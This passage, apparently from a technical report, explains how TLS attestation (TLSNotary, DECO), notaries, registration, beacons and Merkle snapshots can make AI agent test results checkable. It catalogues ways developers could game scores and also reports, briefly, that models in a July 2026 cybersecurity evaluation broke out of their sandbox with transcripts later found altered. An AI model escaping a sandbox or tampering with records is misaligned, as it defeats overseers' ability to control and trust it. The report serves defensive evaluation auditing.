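7. The developer commits to the text of the request and response, and proves in zero-knowledge that this text and every value it gave the notary follow from the rules of TLS.

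TLSNotary calls the delay in steps 5 and 6 deferred decryption. It saves the parties from decrypting the response jointly and makes one kind of cherry-picking harder, because the developer can't read the courier's answer until the notary has a copy of the ciphertext. In DECO with CBC-HMAC, the developer could read the answer and drop the connection before committing to anything. In TLSNotary, the developer can still refuse to complete step 7, but the notary knows that the developer received an answer and then gave up.

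Deferred decryption works for every response in a session if no request depends on an earlier response. But an agent usually has to read one response before it can write the next request. In that case, Xie and colleagues have the two parties jointly decrypt every response except the last. The harness can avoid this joint decryption by opening a new session for each tool call.

In the basic protocol, a dishonest notary can introduce errors into the encrypted request, which is a problem for agents that change things on a website. The developer will notice the errors in step 6, but by then the courier may already have booked the wrong parcel. Xie and colleagues describe a variant that prevents this with no additional traffic, as long as the parties also check each earlier response before sending a request that depends on it.

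### Why proving afterwards is cheaper

The joint computation uses garbled circuits. One party, the garbler, writes the computation as a circuit of logic gates and replaces the 0 and 1 on every wire with random strings called labels. For each gate, it sends the other party, the evaluator, a small encrypted table. With one label for each of the gate's inputs, the evaluator can recover only the matching output label from the table. The evaluator gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides its choice of labels from the garbler. It then works through the circuit without learning any of the values on the wires.

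But the evaluator can't see whether the garbler built the right circuit, so a developer acting as the garbler could build one that leaks the session key to the developer. DECO prevents this with a stronger joint computation in which the parties authenticate every gate. In Xie and colleagues' reconstruction, memory use peaked at 3 GB for a session with 2 KB of data, largely because the parties store prepared data for all the gates.

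Xie and colleagues' alternative, garble-then-prove, needs about 150 MB. The developer can cheat during the session, but the notary will find out. The developer commits to its share of the session secret, and the notary is the first to see each output that both parties need. After the session, the notary's secret s_V no longer protects anything, so the notary can give it to the developer. The developer then knows every input to the computation and can prove that the recorded outputs are correct for s_V and its committed share. If the developer garbled a false circuit, the outputs are wrong and it can't produce a valid proof. The notary can't use this arrangement to spy on the developer, because it only evaluates circuits.

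This needs much less traffic because it uses a proof instead of a joint computation. A garbled circuit takes 256 bits per AND gate, while the proof system QuickSilver takes 1 bit. Xie and colleagues' circuit for the TLS 1.2 handshake has 289,827 AND gates, which is about 9.3 MB of traffic with garbling and about 36 KB with the proof.

They also made the circuit smaller than DECO's, which needed 779,213 AND gates. TLS derives its keys by hashing public text together with a secret. Some of the intermediate hash values are safe to reveal, so the developer can continue the hashing alone from those values. Only 6 of the 19 hash steps that lead to the master secret, from which TLS derives the session keys, need joint computation.

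Computing the AES-GCM tag requires powers of the secret point h, and each multiplication used to compute them takes at least 8,765 AND gates, more than encrypting a block with AES. Xie and colleagues have the parties compute shares of these powers with a separate multiplication protocol, which sends about 2 KB per power and reduces the traffic by a factor of 100.

TLSNotary changed in the same direction. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) describes a version built on DEAP, a form of dual execution, in which the parties run a garbled circuit twice with their roles swapped. TLSNotary (2025) reports that QuickSilver replaced the older proof system, which also used garbled circuits, starting with release alpha.8. The team says this reduced traffic and the effect of network delay.

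QuickSilver also provides the commitment to the transcript. For each bit x of the request and response, the developer holds x and a tag M, and the notary holds two random values K and Δ such that M = K + x·Δ. To claim that a 0 was a 1, the developer would need a tag that differs by Δ, which it doesn't know. Xie and colleagues can convert the tags for 2 KB of data into an ordinary commitment that a zkSNARK can refer to, in 0.28 seconds over a 100 Mbps connection with a 50-millisecond round trip. A proof about the model's next context could then refer to the attested quote without revealing it.

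### Revealing a whole response

After the session, the developer chooses which bytes to disclose. It would hide the API key in its request and show the courier's prices. By default, it must prove in zero knowledge that the recorded ciphertext decrypts to the disclosed bytes, and the work grows with the length of the text.

When the developer can reveal everything the server sent, it can take a shortcut by giving the notary the key for incoming data, so the notary can decrypt the response itself. The request, which contains the API key, stays hidden because it is encrypted under a separate key. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) explains that the developer can't substitute a different key for the incoming data, because it still has to prove that the key derives from the session's secret and the recorded handshake. This proof also addresses the risk that one AES-GCM ciphertext might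 decrypt to two different texts under two keys.

The shortcut works only when the developer discloses all the data in a given direction. If the developer hides an account number in the courier's response, every other disclosed byte of that response goes through the slower proof.

### How proxy mode works

In proxy mode, the developer runs an ordinary TLS client and holds all the keys from the start. The notary opens the connection to the courier, passes the encrypted records back and forth and keeps a copy. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) sets out the proof that follows the session:

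- The developer takes the master secret as its private input. It proves that it has correctly derived the session keys from it, and also the contents of the two "Finished" messages, the encrypted test messages that end the handshake.
- It proves that the two Finished messages in the notary's recording decrypt to exactly these contents. Only somebody who took part in the key exchange could know a master secret that fits.
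- The notary checks the authentication tags on all the later records, which ties the courier's quote to the same keys.

The relaying variant of DECO still starts with a joint handshake. TLSNotary omits this step and relies on the Finished messages to tie the developer to one key. To decrypt the courier's ciphertext to a different plaintext with a second key, the developer would need a master secret that yields both that key and the two Finished messages.

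The proof does not rule out tampering on the network path between the notary and the courier. The developer has the keys while the courier is answering. If it also controls a point on that path, it can let the genuine handshake pass and then replace the courier's answer with its own, correctly encrypted and tagged, and every step of the proof would still succeed. The notary therefore has to be sure that its connection ends at the courier's server. An attacker could redirect the connection by tampering with DNS, which translates domain names into network addresses, or BGP, which networks use to announce routes to each other.

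TLSNotary's developers correctly call these well-understood attacks that affect internet infrastructure in general. But some AI developers are unusual adversaries because they also run large cloud networks, as Google and Microsoft do, so an auditor would at least want to know whose network the notary's machine is on. This matters much less in MPC mode, because the developer doesn't have the keys until the notary has the response.

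Proxy mode can also change what the agent sees. Many websites block requests from data centres to keep out bots, so if the notary's server is in one, the agent may get an error page instead of the exchange rates. Routing the traffic through a home connection avoids the block but puts another third party between the notary and the website. TLSNotary's developers count this as a reason to prefer MPC mode, in which the prover's own device connects to the website. That is a good reason for a person proving a bank balance from a phone, but a developer's harness probably runs in a data centre too and would face the same blocks in either mode.

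The modes also differ in what the notary learns about the test. In proxy mode, the notary necessarily knows which websites the agent visits. TLSNotary's *FAQ* states that a notary in MPC mode doesn't learn the server's name and sees only the time of the session, the lengths of the messages, the number of round trips and the type of encryption. This difference could matter if the test tasks are secret, since a list of visited sites reveals a good deal about them.

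### What the two modes cost

The figures below are running times for one session, including preparation, with a 1 KB request. The simulated connections are home cable (20 megabits per second, 20 milliseconds of delay), mobile 5G (30 megabits, 30 milliseconds) and fibre (100 megabits, 15 milliseconds). The first three rows come from TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (May 2026), and the next three from the team's measurements of the full-reveal shortcut on a slightly weaker desktop processor. The last row comes from TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026), which used a cloud machine with 16 virtual processors.

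| Response | Connection | Disclosure | MPC mode | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 KB | Cable | One byte hidden | 14.5 s | 1.6 s |
| 2 KB | 5G | One byte hidden | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| 2 KB | Fibre | One byte hidden | 3.6 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 KB | Cable | One byte hidden | 14.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 51 KB | Cable | One byte hidden | 17.4 s | 4.6 s |
| 51 KB | Cable | Everything revealed | about 14.5 s | about 1.6 s |
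| 10 KB | 100 megabits, 25 ms | Proof over the whole response | about 5 s | not measured |

All of these are averages of the team's own tests, and they predate Beta 1, which TLSNotary announced with further performance improvements.

On a slow connection, MPC mode spends most of its time uploading the 30 MB of garbled circuits. The upload takes about 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second and about 1 second at a gigabit. Proxy mode skips this upload, so it is 12.5 times faster at 5 megabits but only 1.8 times faster at a gigabit. A company that trains language models has fast connections, so it should choose between the modes based more on security than on speed.

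Delay caused by distance is harder to reduce. MPC mode needs about 40 rounds of messages between prover and verifier. With a round trip of 200 milliseconds, a session took 13.3 seconds in MPC mode and 6.2 seconds in proxy mode. Xie and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran their protocol against the live APIs of Coinbase and Twitter, with the verifier in California and provers in 18 cities. The work that must happen during the connection took between 0.3 and 10 seconds, depending on the city. They suggest placing verifiers near the provers.

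The invoice test has 100 tasks, each with one session for the bank and one for the courier. MPC mode over fibre would take 12 minutes in total, and proxy mode a little over 3. MPC mode would send about 6 GB, compared with the 95 GB estimated for DECO. Most of this work doesn't have to delay the agent, because the harness can prepare for a session while the model is still writing its next call. On cable, preparation takes about 13 of the 14.5 seconds, so the agent would wait for perhaps a second and a half.

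Suppose the bank publishes its rates on a 500 KB page. On cable, hiding even one byte adds roughly 0.06 seconds per kilobyte of the page in both modes. If this rate holds beyond the 51 KB that the team tested, the session would take about 43 seconds in MPC mode and 31 seconds in proxy mode. But the page is public, so the developer has no reason to hide any of it and can use the full-reveal shortcut. The session should then take hardly longer than for a short page. For public data, the FAQ recommends simple relaying instead, since the privacy features are unnecessary there.

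A browser usually loads a page from several servers, and each one needs a separate session unless the harness fetches and attests only the page's text.

Long requests still require large uploads in MPC mode. TLSNotary's 2025 documentation estimates that the prover uploads 39 MB for a 1 KB request and a 100 KB response, of which 10 MB is for the request. If that part grows in proportion to request size, an agent that submits a 20 KB document would upload about 200 MB for the request alone. Agents read far more than they write on most web tasks, so the upload size limits only some tests.

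### Why an absent auditor has to trust the notary

As in DECO, a notary that colludes with the developer can forge a session, because together they hold the whole key. They could write the invoice total into the bank's page, and the notary would sign a statement that it witnessed the session. The notary could also give the developer Δ, which would let the developer change any bit of the committed transcript.

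An auditor who examines the evidence later cannot tell from it whether the notary colluded. The proof does convince the notary, who took part in the session and knows whether it colluded. Cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof, and TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) says all current protocols for proving TLS sessions have this property, whichever mode they use.

The signed statement, or attestation, contains commitments to the transcript and to the server's identity. If the notary is honest, the developer can't disclose anything that differs from these commitments, and it can still hide its API key. The auditor, or anyone else who receives the file, can check all of this at any time. They only have to trust that the notary took part in a real session and kept its secrets private.

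In an audit for a single regulator, the regulator's staff could run the verifier, so they would not have to trust an outside party about the session. Their software would need to be online for all 100 tasks. They should decide in advance what happens if it fails during a task, because otherwise a developer could blame a bad attempt on the connection and start again. The public would have to trust the regulator, but it already relies on the regulator to judge whether the test was good.

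An independent notary suits results that several regulators or customers want to check later. The developer should not choose the notary alone, and certainly should not run it. TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026) describes how the payment service Peer attested bank transfers in proxy mode while holding the only signing key, so one compromised operator could have attested a payment that never happened. Peer has since moved the key into a secure enclave at Amazon's cloud service. TLSNotary's developers, who acknowledge that they are not neutral, accept that this made signatures harder to forge but object that the enclave now reads users' login details. They suggest running the verifier's side of TLSNotary inside an enclave, which protects the signing key while the data stays encrypted. An auditor who accepts signatures from such an enclave trusts Amazon, and needs to know that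 the enclave is running the right code.

Requiring signatures from several notaries also reduces the trust placed in any one of them. If the auditor accepts a page only when at least two of three notaries have signed it, the developer has to corrupt two of them. If each notary independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least two are dishonest is about 0.7%. The rule still works when one notary is offline. Some blockchain projects also make notaries deposit money that they lose if they misbehave.

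For web pages, such a penalty may do little to deter a notary, because somebody must first show that the notary lied, and a forged session looks the same as a real one.

With several notaries, each one needs its own session. Splitting a single session's verifier between several parties would be stronger, but TLSNotary's developers say this is not yet practical. The harness therefore has to fetch the same page two or three times, which doubles or triples the overhead, and the answers may differ. The bank's rates for 3 March will stay the same, but the courier could return a new price or quote number with every request. With three notaries, a request that books a parcel would book three parcels. For such calls, the auditor can require several signatures only on the parts of the response that should stay the same, and has to rely on one notary for the rest. The developer must also commit in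 advance to which session supplies the text that the model reads. Otherwise, it could fetch three quotes and give the model the most convenient one.

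## What can still be false when the response is genuine?

If the auditor trusts the notary, and the notary has signed every session in the invoice test, the auditor knows which bytes the servers behind certain domain names sent, but not whether the data is true. IPTF notes that if a website serves false data, the transcript is technically valid but its meaning is wrong. Designers of these systems mostly exclude this problem by assumption. The guarantees that Zhang and colleagues prove hold only for an honest server, and Grigor and colleagues assume that every outside service behaves as described and doesn't collude with the party running the agent.

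These assumptions are reasonable for a customer who wants to prove a bank balance, because the bank gains nothing by lying for the customer. In an agent test, the developer chooses the tools, writes the harness and decides when to run the test, so it has several ways to get a misleading score from genuine responses.

### Sources that the developer controls

A TLS certificate doesn't show who pays for a domain. Suppose the invoice task lets the agent take the exchange rate from any website. A few weeks before the test, the developer sets up a site with historical exchange rates and puts the final invoice total at the bottom of the page for 3 March. The agent finds the page and copies the total, and the notary signs a genuine session.

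A "currency API" on the developer's own domain could also forward each question to a stronger model, or to an employee, and return the answer. The proofs for the model with hash H(W) would all verify, but the score would mostly measure the hidden helper's ability.

The developer doesn't need its own domain if the agent reads pages that anyone can edit. It can add the total to a wiki article the evening before the run and remove it the next day. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that somebody could use their findings to plant benchmark answers online and raise an agent's score.

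The best defence is an allow-list of domains the agent may contact, which the auditor approves before the run. The developer then has to disclose the server's name for every session, and the auditor rejects any name that isn't on the list. For the invoice task, the list needs only the bank and the courier. An allow-list works less well when the agent browses freely, because a useful list would contain thousands of sites. The list also has to exclude sites that the public can edit, or name particular pages and require versions older than the test tasks.

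Some developers also run services that are nearly essential to agents. Google makes both models and a search engine, so an auditor who allows Google Search in a test of a Google model relies on a source that the prover controls. The auditor could require another company's search engine, but this might lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model.

### The best of many attempts

Even when the model, the servers and the notary are all honest, a developer can inflate a test score by cherry-picking successful attempts. If the model passes each invoice task with probability 0.2, ten hidden attempts per task raise the chance of at least one pass to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89. A model that normally solves 20 of the 100 tasks could therefore appear to solve 89. The developer would need only five or six attempts per task to claim 71.

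The gain is much smaller if the developer has to publish a complete run. If the tasks are independent, an honest run's score has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, so the best of ten complete runs would average about 26. The auditor should therefore check that all 100 published attempts come from the same run.

Registration makes it harder for a developer to report only the runs that favor it. Before the run starts, the developer publishes an entry with the hash of the model weights H(W), a hash of the harness code, the list of tasks, the time limits and the number of attempts per task. Medical researchers register clinical trials for a similar reason. The auditor then accepts only results that belong to the entry and counts a task without a result as a failure. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the auditor should count a missing result as a success, because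 the developer benefits when the model fails.

The developer can still rehearse before registering a run. It attempts each task over ordinary HTTPS, without a notary, and writes down the random numbers with which the model happened to pass. Then it registers the run and reuses those numbers. The bank's page hasn't changed, so the model will probably make the same choices.

To stop this, the random numbers have to come from a value that nobody knows at registration. A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new, unpredictable value at regular intervals. One example is drand, which several independent organisations run together. The registration specifies a future beacon value B, and the harness must compute the randomness for turn t of each task as ρ_t = Hash(B ∥ task ∥ t). The inference proof has to show that the model used exactly this randomness. The developer could still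 learn from rehearsals that its model passes a fifth of the time, but couldn't use them to choose the lucky attempts.

The developer might also register ten runs and advertise one. A public list would show the other nine, but the auditor would have to look for them, and slightly changing a single weight gives practically the same model a different hash. A regulator that assigns each model one test date would leave less room for this. It should also keep the tasks secret until the developer has registered, so that the developer can't adjust the prompts to fit the tasks.

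Developers rarely report even the basic facts that a registration would contain. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, examined 41 documents that report evaluations and found that 13% stated the elicitation budget, meaning the effort that went into getting good performance from the model. This figure is rough because the people who coded the documents often disagreed. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form in which developers can enter "unknown" for facts they don't have. This would be an improvement, but auditors would still have to take the developer's word for the entries, whereas a registration would let them check the entries against an earlier record.

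### Old responses

In March, the courier's API returns a single price for each shipment. In April, it adds a fuel surcharge in a separate field, which the model tends to overlook. After the change, the harness gives the model an attested response that the developer kept from March. The notary's signature is still valid, and the checking script takes the correct price from the same old response, so the invoice passes.

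Grigor and colleagues concede that their system doesn't prevent such a replay. They suggest adding cryptographic timestamps or values from a beacon such as Drand.

An online verifier can send the prover a nonce, a random number generated for that one check. The evidence must contain the nonce, so the prover can't have produced the evidence earlier. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested this with a software emulation of a TPM, a security chip that signs statements about a computer's state. The signed statement included a fresh nonce and a hash of an agent's recorded result. The check failed when he answered a new nonce with an old statement, and when he attached a forged result to a valid statement. He used an invented agent record and no real chip, so the experiment shows that the protocol's logic works but not that hardware would withstand an attack.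 For web sessions, the notary could sign the nonce together with the commitment to the transcript.

An auditor who arrives months later can't send a nonce in time. Sokolov lists two alternatives from the internet's standard architecture for attestation: synchronised clocks, and identifiers that a trusted party issues to everyone for a certain period. A beacon value can serve as such an identifier. If the notary signs the latest beacon value with each session, the session can't be older than that value. If the notary also publishes a hash of the signed evidence immediately, everyone can see that the evidence existed by then. Together, the two steps place the session within a short interval.

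A fresh session can still contain an old page, since many websites serve stored copies. The bank's table shows the date of each rate, so the auditor can check it. The auditor should accept only courier quotes that state when they were issued.

### Requests that the model did not make

In the next attack, the model misreads the order and asks for the price of shipping a 21-kilogram parcel instead of a 12-kilogram one. The harness secretly corrects the weight before sending the request to the courier, which returns a genuine price for the right parcel. The model puts that price on the invoice and passes.

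To prevent this, the verifier has to check that each request matches the call that the model wrote. Grigor and colleagues fix Parse and Inject, the functions that turn the model's output into the request, by listing their hashes in the agent's identity document. The verifier recomputes the request from the model's output and compares it with the one in the attested session, except for the hidden API key.

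A query template like DECO's is enough for a single question agreed in advance, but in an agent test nobody knows the question until the model writes it, so the verifier can specify in advance only the rule for building the request.

Harnesses often shorten long pages before the model reads them, and a harness that can choose where to cut could remove a malicious instruction from a safety test. A fixed, agreed function should therefore turn the raw response into the text that the model sees.

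Even if every request matches a call, the harness can put responses in the wrong places. Suppose the agent asks for the same quote at turns 5 and 14, and the courier raises its price in between. Both responses answer the same request, so the harness can swap them or use one twice. It can also save the test's state at turn 13 and repeat turn 14 until the courier returns a convenient price, then leave the other attempts out of the trace.

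The evidence therefore has to show where in the run each call was made. Before each connection, the developer could give the notary a commitment to the run's registration number, the turn t, the context h_t and the request q_t, and the notary would sign the commitment and the session together. The context contains all the earlier outputs and responses, so the signed session fits only one place in one run and can't be replayed in another. If the notary reports two sessions for turn 14, the auditor knows the developer repeated the turn. If the model's output at turn 9 contains a call but there is no session for turn 9, the harness dropped the call or the connection failed.

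Failed connections are hard to verify because TLS attestation covers what a server sent, and a server that doesn't answer sends nothing. In proxy mode, the notary opens the connection itself, so it can confirm that the server was down. In MPC mode, the developer's machine opens the connection, so the notary can't tell whether the server was down or the developer cut the connection. A test for dangerous capabilities should probably use proxy mode, or at least limit the number of failed calls allowed in a valid run.

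The auditor also needs evidence that the agent has no other connection to the internet. If the agent can download files through its shell without going through the notary, the signed sessions may all be genuine and still omit a page that affected the agent's answer.

### Servers that answer clients differently

The API key belongs to the developer's own account with the courier, which may treat that account specially. For example, the account could have a negotiated flat rate of 15 euros per parcel, or it could be a test account that always returns the same sample quote. The task then becomes trivial, because the model no longer has to choose between services or read a price table. Similarly, if the bank's website shows a simpler page to visitors from one country, the developer can run the harness there.

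Servers can answer different people differently. One of Zhang and colleagues' applications lets a customer prove what price an online shop charged them, as evidence that the shop charges some people more than others. In an agent test, an auditor therefore can't infer from one attested response what another client would have received.

The registration can fix the type of account, the location of the client and the hours of the run. It's better if the auditor opens the courier account and supplies the key. If a request, unlike a booking, doesn't change anything, the auditor can also send it from its own machine at about the same time and compare the answers. A difference doesn't prove cheating, since prices change, but a consistent difference over 100 tasks would be suspicious. A courier that knows the auditor's account and wants to help the developer could still give both of them the easy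 answers.

### Benchmark answers on the live web

A genuine response can also spoil a test even when the developer is honest. Suppose the invoice tasks are public and somebody has posted worked solutions on a forum. The agent searches for the wording of its task, finds the forum and copies the total.

Researchers have measured how often this happens. In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), Han, Mankikar and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on common benchmarks and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the test from Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues, using mostly medical exam questions, looked for pages on any website that contained the answer. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old evaluation logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

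| Study | Test | Agent | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Three Perplexity agents | 3.4% of questions |
| Han and colleagues | SimpleQA (short factual questions) | Three Perplexity agents | 1.0–1.2% |
| Han and colleagues | GPQA (graduate science questions) | Three Perplexity agents | 1.9–4.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | Tongyi Deep Research | 24% |
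| Wang and colleagues | MedQA (medical licensing exams) | Tongyi Deep Research | 2.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 MedQA questions | Gemini Deep Research | 60% |
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 MedQA questions | Step Deep Research | 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | First 100 MedQA questions | Valyu Deep Research | 0% |
| Hamin and Edelman | Cybench (computer security tasks) | Models that CAISI tested | At least 0.3% of logs |

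These shares don't show how much the scores rose. The 15% drop that Han and colleagues at Scale AI saw after blocking Hugging Face applies only to the affected questions. If it means percentage points, the total for Humanity's Last Exam would change by about half a point. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of the 100 questions, yet it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it. On MedMCQA, the leaks mattered a bit more. Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, answered 87.3% of the questions correctly. The figures that Wang and colleagues report imply a score of about 85% without the questions whose answers it had found.

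Wang and colleagues report that accuracy was inflated by at most 4%, on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the gap between the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) and on the 77 for which no search returned a suspicious address (20.8%). But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which can account for at most 2 points. Even 2 points can change a ranking at the top of a leaderboard.

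Allow-lists reduce this problem only if the benchmark's questions don't come from the allowed sources. Valyu Deep Research found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, possibly because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, which was built from PubMed articles. Blocking individual sites doesn't help much either. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, total scores fell only modestly, whereas limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release lowered them further. This suggests that later pages on other sites also raised scores, although the date filter may miss pages that don't state when they were published.

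The remaining defence is to read the transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes having language models score each transcript against a list of known ways to cheat on a benchmark, with examples. Such reviewers miss some cases. The automatic detector that Wang and colleagues used found five of every six leaks that human reviewers had marked in one dataset. TLS attestation makes transcript review more reliable if the developer reveals each page in full, because the reviewer can then read what the server sent.

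Angulo and colleagues argue that the makers of a benchmark can't certify in advance that it is free of this kind of contamination, because the contamination depends on what an agent does in a particular run. They also warn against relying on the agent's own records. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their sandbox, and an independent investigation found that the transcripts had been altered. A notary's signed evidence is out of the agent's reach, so it would at least reveal changes to attested responses.

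The agent may also have succeeded with little help from the genuine pages it retrieved. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, the model MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, without any tools. The auditor can detect this by running the same tasks without web access and comparing the scores.

### Which defence stops which failure

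An auditor that takes part in the sessions replaces the notary and can send its own nonces. It can also release the tasks one at a time, so the developer can't rehearse them, and it sees every session the developer abandons. This takes more of the auditor's time than the other defences and still doesn't prevent several of the failures.

| Failure | Nonce or beacon | Registration | Allow-list | Request binding | Auditor in the session |
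|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer controls the source | No | No | Yes, unless a listed site is open to editing or belongs to the developer | No | No |
| Developer picks the best attempt | Only if it also sets the model's randomness | Yes, together with a beacon | No | No | Yes, if the tasks are secret until the start |
| Old response | Yes | No | No | Yes, if it includes the run and turn | Yes |
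| Wrong, dropped or reordered request | No | No | No | Yes, if it includes the turn | Only if the auditor also checks the requests |
| Special treatment by the server | No | Partly, by fixing the account and location | No | No | Partly, by repeating requests |
| Answer on the live web | No | No | Partly | No | No, but the auditor can read revealed pages |

None of these defences helps when an approved website is wrong, or when its owner secretly favours the developer. The auditor can compare the bank's exchange rates with those of another central bank. The courier's quotes have no second source, because only the courier sets its prices. If the auditor can't trust the quotes, the test needs a different tool, or a frozen copy of price data that the auditor has checked beforehand.

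## Can the web pages, databases and files be fixed in advance?

If the auditor doubts the courier's live quotes, the test can use a saved copy of them. An environment snapshot is a frozen copy of the pages, databases and files that an agent may use. The auditor or the benchmark's makers commit to it before the test. The developer then doesn't need a notary for every tool response and only has to show that the response comes from the snapshot. For a web page, this proof takes a few hundred bytes.

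### Committing to a set of pages

Suppose the auditor saves 100,000 web pages for the invoice test, including the bank's exchange rates. It builds the commitment in three steps:

1. It writes every request in one canonical form, because different addresses can lead to the same page. An agreed rule might put the domain name in small letters, sort the parameters and remove tracking codes. The hash of the canonical request is the page's key, k_i.
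2. It computes a leaf for each page, L_i = Hash(k_i ∥ Hash(page_i) ∥ z_i). The random string z_i keeps the page hidden.
3. It sorts the leaves by key, joins them in a Merkle tree and publishes the root R.

A tree with 16 levels holds up to 65,536 leaves and one with 17 levels holds up to 131,072, so 100,000 pages need 17 levels. When the agent asks for the bank's page, the harness returns the saved copy, and the developer supplies z_i and the 17 neighbouring hashes on the way to the root. With SHA-256, these hashes take 544 bytes. The verifier accepts the page if the root computed from the request, the page, z_i and the hashes equals R.

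Larger collections need only slightly longer paths. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of hard research questions on a fixed set of 100,195 documents, which also needs a path of 17 hashes. *CORE* (2026) describes a related benchmark that uses all the longer articles in the English Wikipedia of 1 November 2023. These 6,083,989 documents need a path of 23 hashes, or 736 bytes.

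The invoice test has 19 responses in each of 100 tasks, so it would need about 1 MB of paths. Attesting just two calls per task in TLSNotary's MPC mode would take about 6 GB of traffic. If the snapshot is public, the auditor doesn't need the paths. The documents of Chen and colleagues contain about 3.2 GB of text, so the auditor can store them all and look up each page.

Paths are most useful when the developer wants to hide the trace and prove in zero knowledge that the model read pages from the snapshot. The proof then has to include the hashing. At 64 bytes per hash step, hashing an average document from Chen and colleagues' set takes about 505 steps, while the path takes 34. Their search tool shows the model only the first 512 tokens of each document, so giving each excerpt its own leaf in the snapshot would avoid most of the hashing.

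Publishing a root prevents later changes to the pages but doesn't show that they are authentic. If the developer builds the snapshot, it can write the invoice total into the bank's page before publishing the root, and every path will still be valid. The auditor should therefore collect the pages, or require the developer to attest each page over TLS when saving it. TLSNotary's proxy mode took 1.6 seconds for a fully revealed response over a cable connection. At that rate, attesting 100,000 pages one after another would take about 44 hours. The developer has to do this only once, and any number of later tests can use the same evidence.

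### Requests outside the snapshot

Agents also ask for pages that nobody saved. The harness then returns an agreed error message, but the developer has to prove that the page is missing from the saved set. Otherwise, the developer could hide useful pages in a test that it wants the agent to fail.

Sorting the leaves by key lets the developer prove that a page is not in the snapshot. The developer computes the page's key and opens two adjacent leaves, one with a smaller key and one with a larger key. If the page were in the snapshot, its leaf would be between them. The two paths take at most 1,088 bytes. The argument fails if the tree is not properly sorted, because a developer who built the tree could put a page in the wrong place and then prove both that it is in the snapshot and that it isn't. Somebody who has the whole snapshot therefore has to check the order once.

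If the rule for the canonical form is too strict, the agent also gets an error when it writes two parameters in an unusual order, and if the rule is too loose, it treats different pages as the same. For example, a rule that drops the `date` parameter from the bank's address would give the agent the rates for the wrong day.

A snapshot of a website, unlike the live site, can't answer requests that nobody foresaw. *TimeWarp* (2026), a study that tests web agents on several historical versions of the same sites, rejects using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, for this reason. An agent that fills in a form or follows an unarchived link gets an error. The archive also limits how fast a client can fetch pages.

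The auditor could save the courier's quotes for every weight, destination and type of service, but it's simpler to freeze the price table and a small program that calculates quotes from it. The response is then computed instead of read from a stored page, so the developer has to prove that computation too.

### Search is a computation

The same is true of search engines. If the agent searches the snapshot and receives five documents, their paths prove that they belong to the snapshot, but not that they are the best five matches. The developer could leave out a relevant document or put the one containing the answer at the top.

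Chen and colleagues measured how much the search tool matters by giving the same models two tools for searching the same documents. One, BM25, is a classic formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, with more weight on rare words. The other, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, is a neural network that turns texts into lists of numbers and finds documents whose lists resemble the query's.

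| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |

A developer who secretly used the better search tool could therefore more than double the score of one of these models without forging any documents. *OWE-Bench* gives its agents a web snapshot dated 1 October 2026 and acknowledges that this doesn't control the search rankings.

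To prove a BM25 search, the developer needs a committed index that lists the documents containing each word. It then proves that it read the list for every word in the query, added up the scores correctly, and left out no document that scored higher than the fifth result. These lists can be long, because a common word can occur in most of the 100,000 documents. To prove a search with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the developer has to prove that it ran a second model, with 8 billion parameters, and then compared the output with 100,195 stored embeddings.

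Repeating the search is much easier for the auditor, since neither the documents nor the search tool needs to be secret. The registration should fix the index, the software version and a rule for ties. The agent can also search without an index, as in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), which lets agents search the documents of *BrowseComp-Plus* with ordinary command-line tools. A plain text search has an exact answer, so it is easy to check by repeating it, but the command has to read all 3.2 GB of documents.

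### Data that the agent changes

The snapshot so far is read-only, but the invoice agent also writes files. A Merkle tree can cover these too. Suppose the sandbox has 60,000 files, and each leaf contains a file's path, permissions and content hash. The root of this tree is the state root, S_t, which commits to the entire contents of the sandbox after turn t.

Now the agent edits the file `invoice.txt` to replace the total 1,912.40 with 1,284.50. The developer gives the verifier the old text and the 16 neighbouring hashes on the file's path, which take 512 bytes. The verifier does the following:

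- It computes the old leaf, follows the path upwards and checks that the result is S_t.
- It makes the edit that the model's call describes, which gives the new text.
- It computes the new leaf and follows the path again with the same 16 hashes. The result is S_{t+1}.

Changing another file in the same step would alter at least one of the neighbouring hashes. These stay the same, so the developer can't have done that.

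Creating a file is harder, because a new leaf shifts the others in a sorted tree. Many designs avoid this with a sparse Merkle tree, which has a place for every possible key and gives all the empty places the same known value. Creating a file then replaces an empty leaf. The evidence stays short because most of the neighbours on the path are also empty, so the verifier already knows their hashes. The root depends only on the final contents, not on the order in which the agent wrote them.

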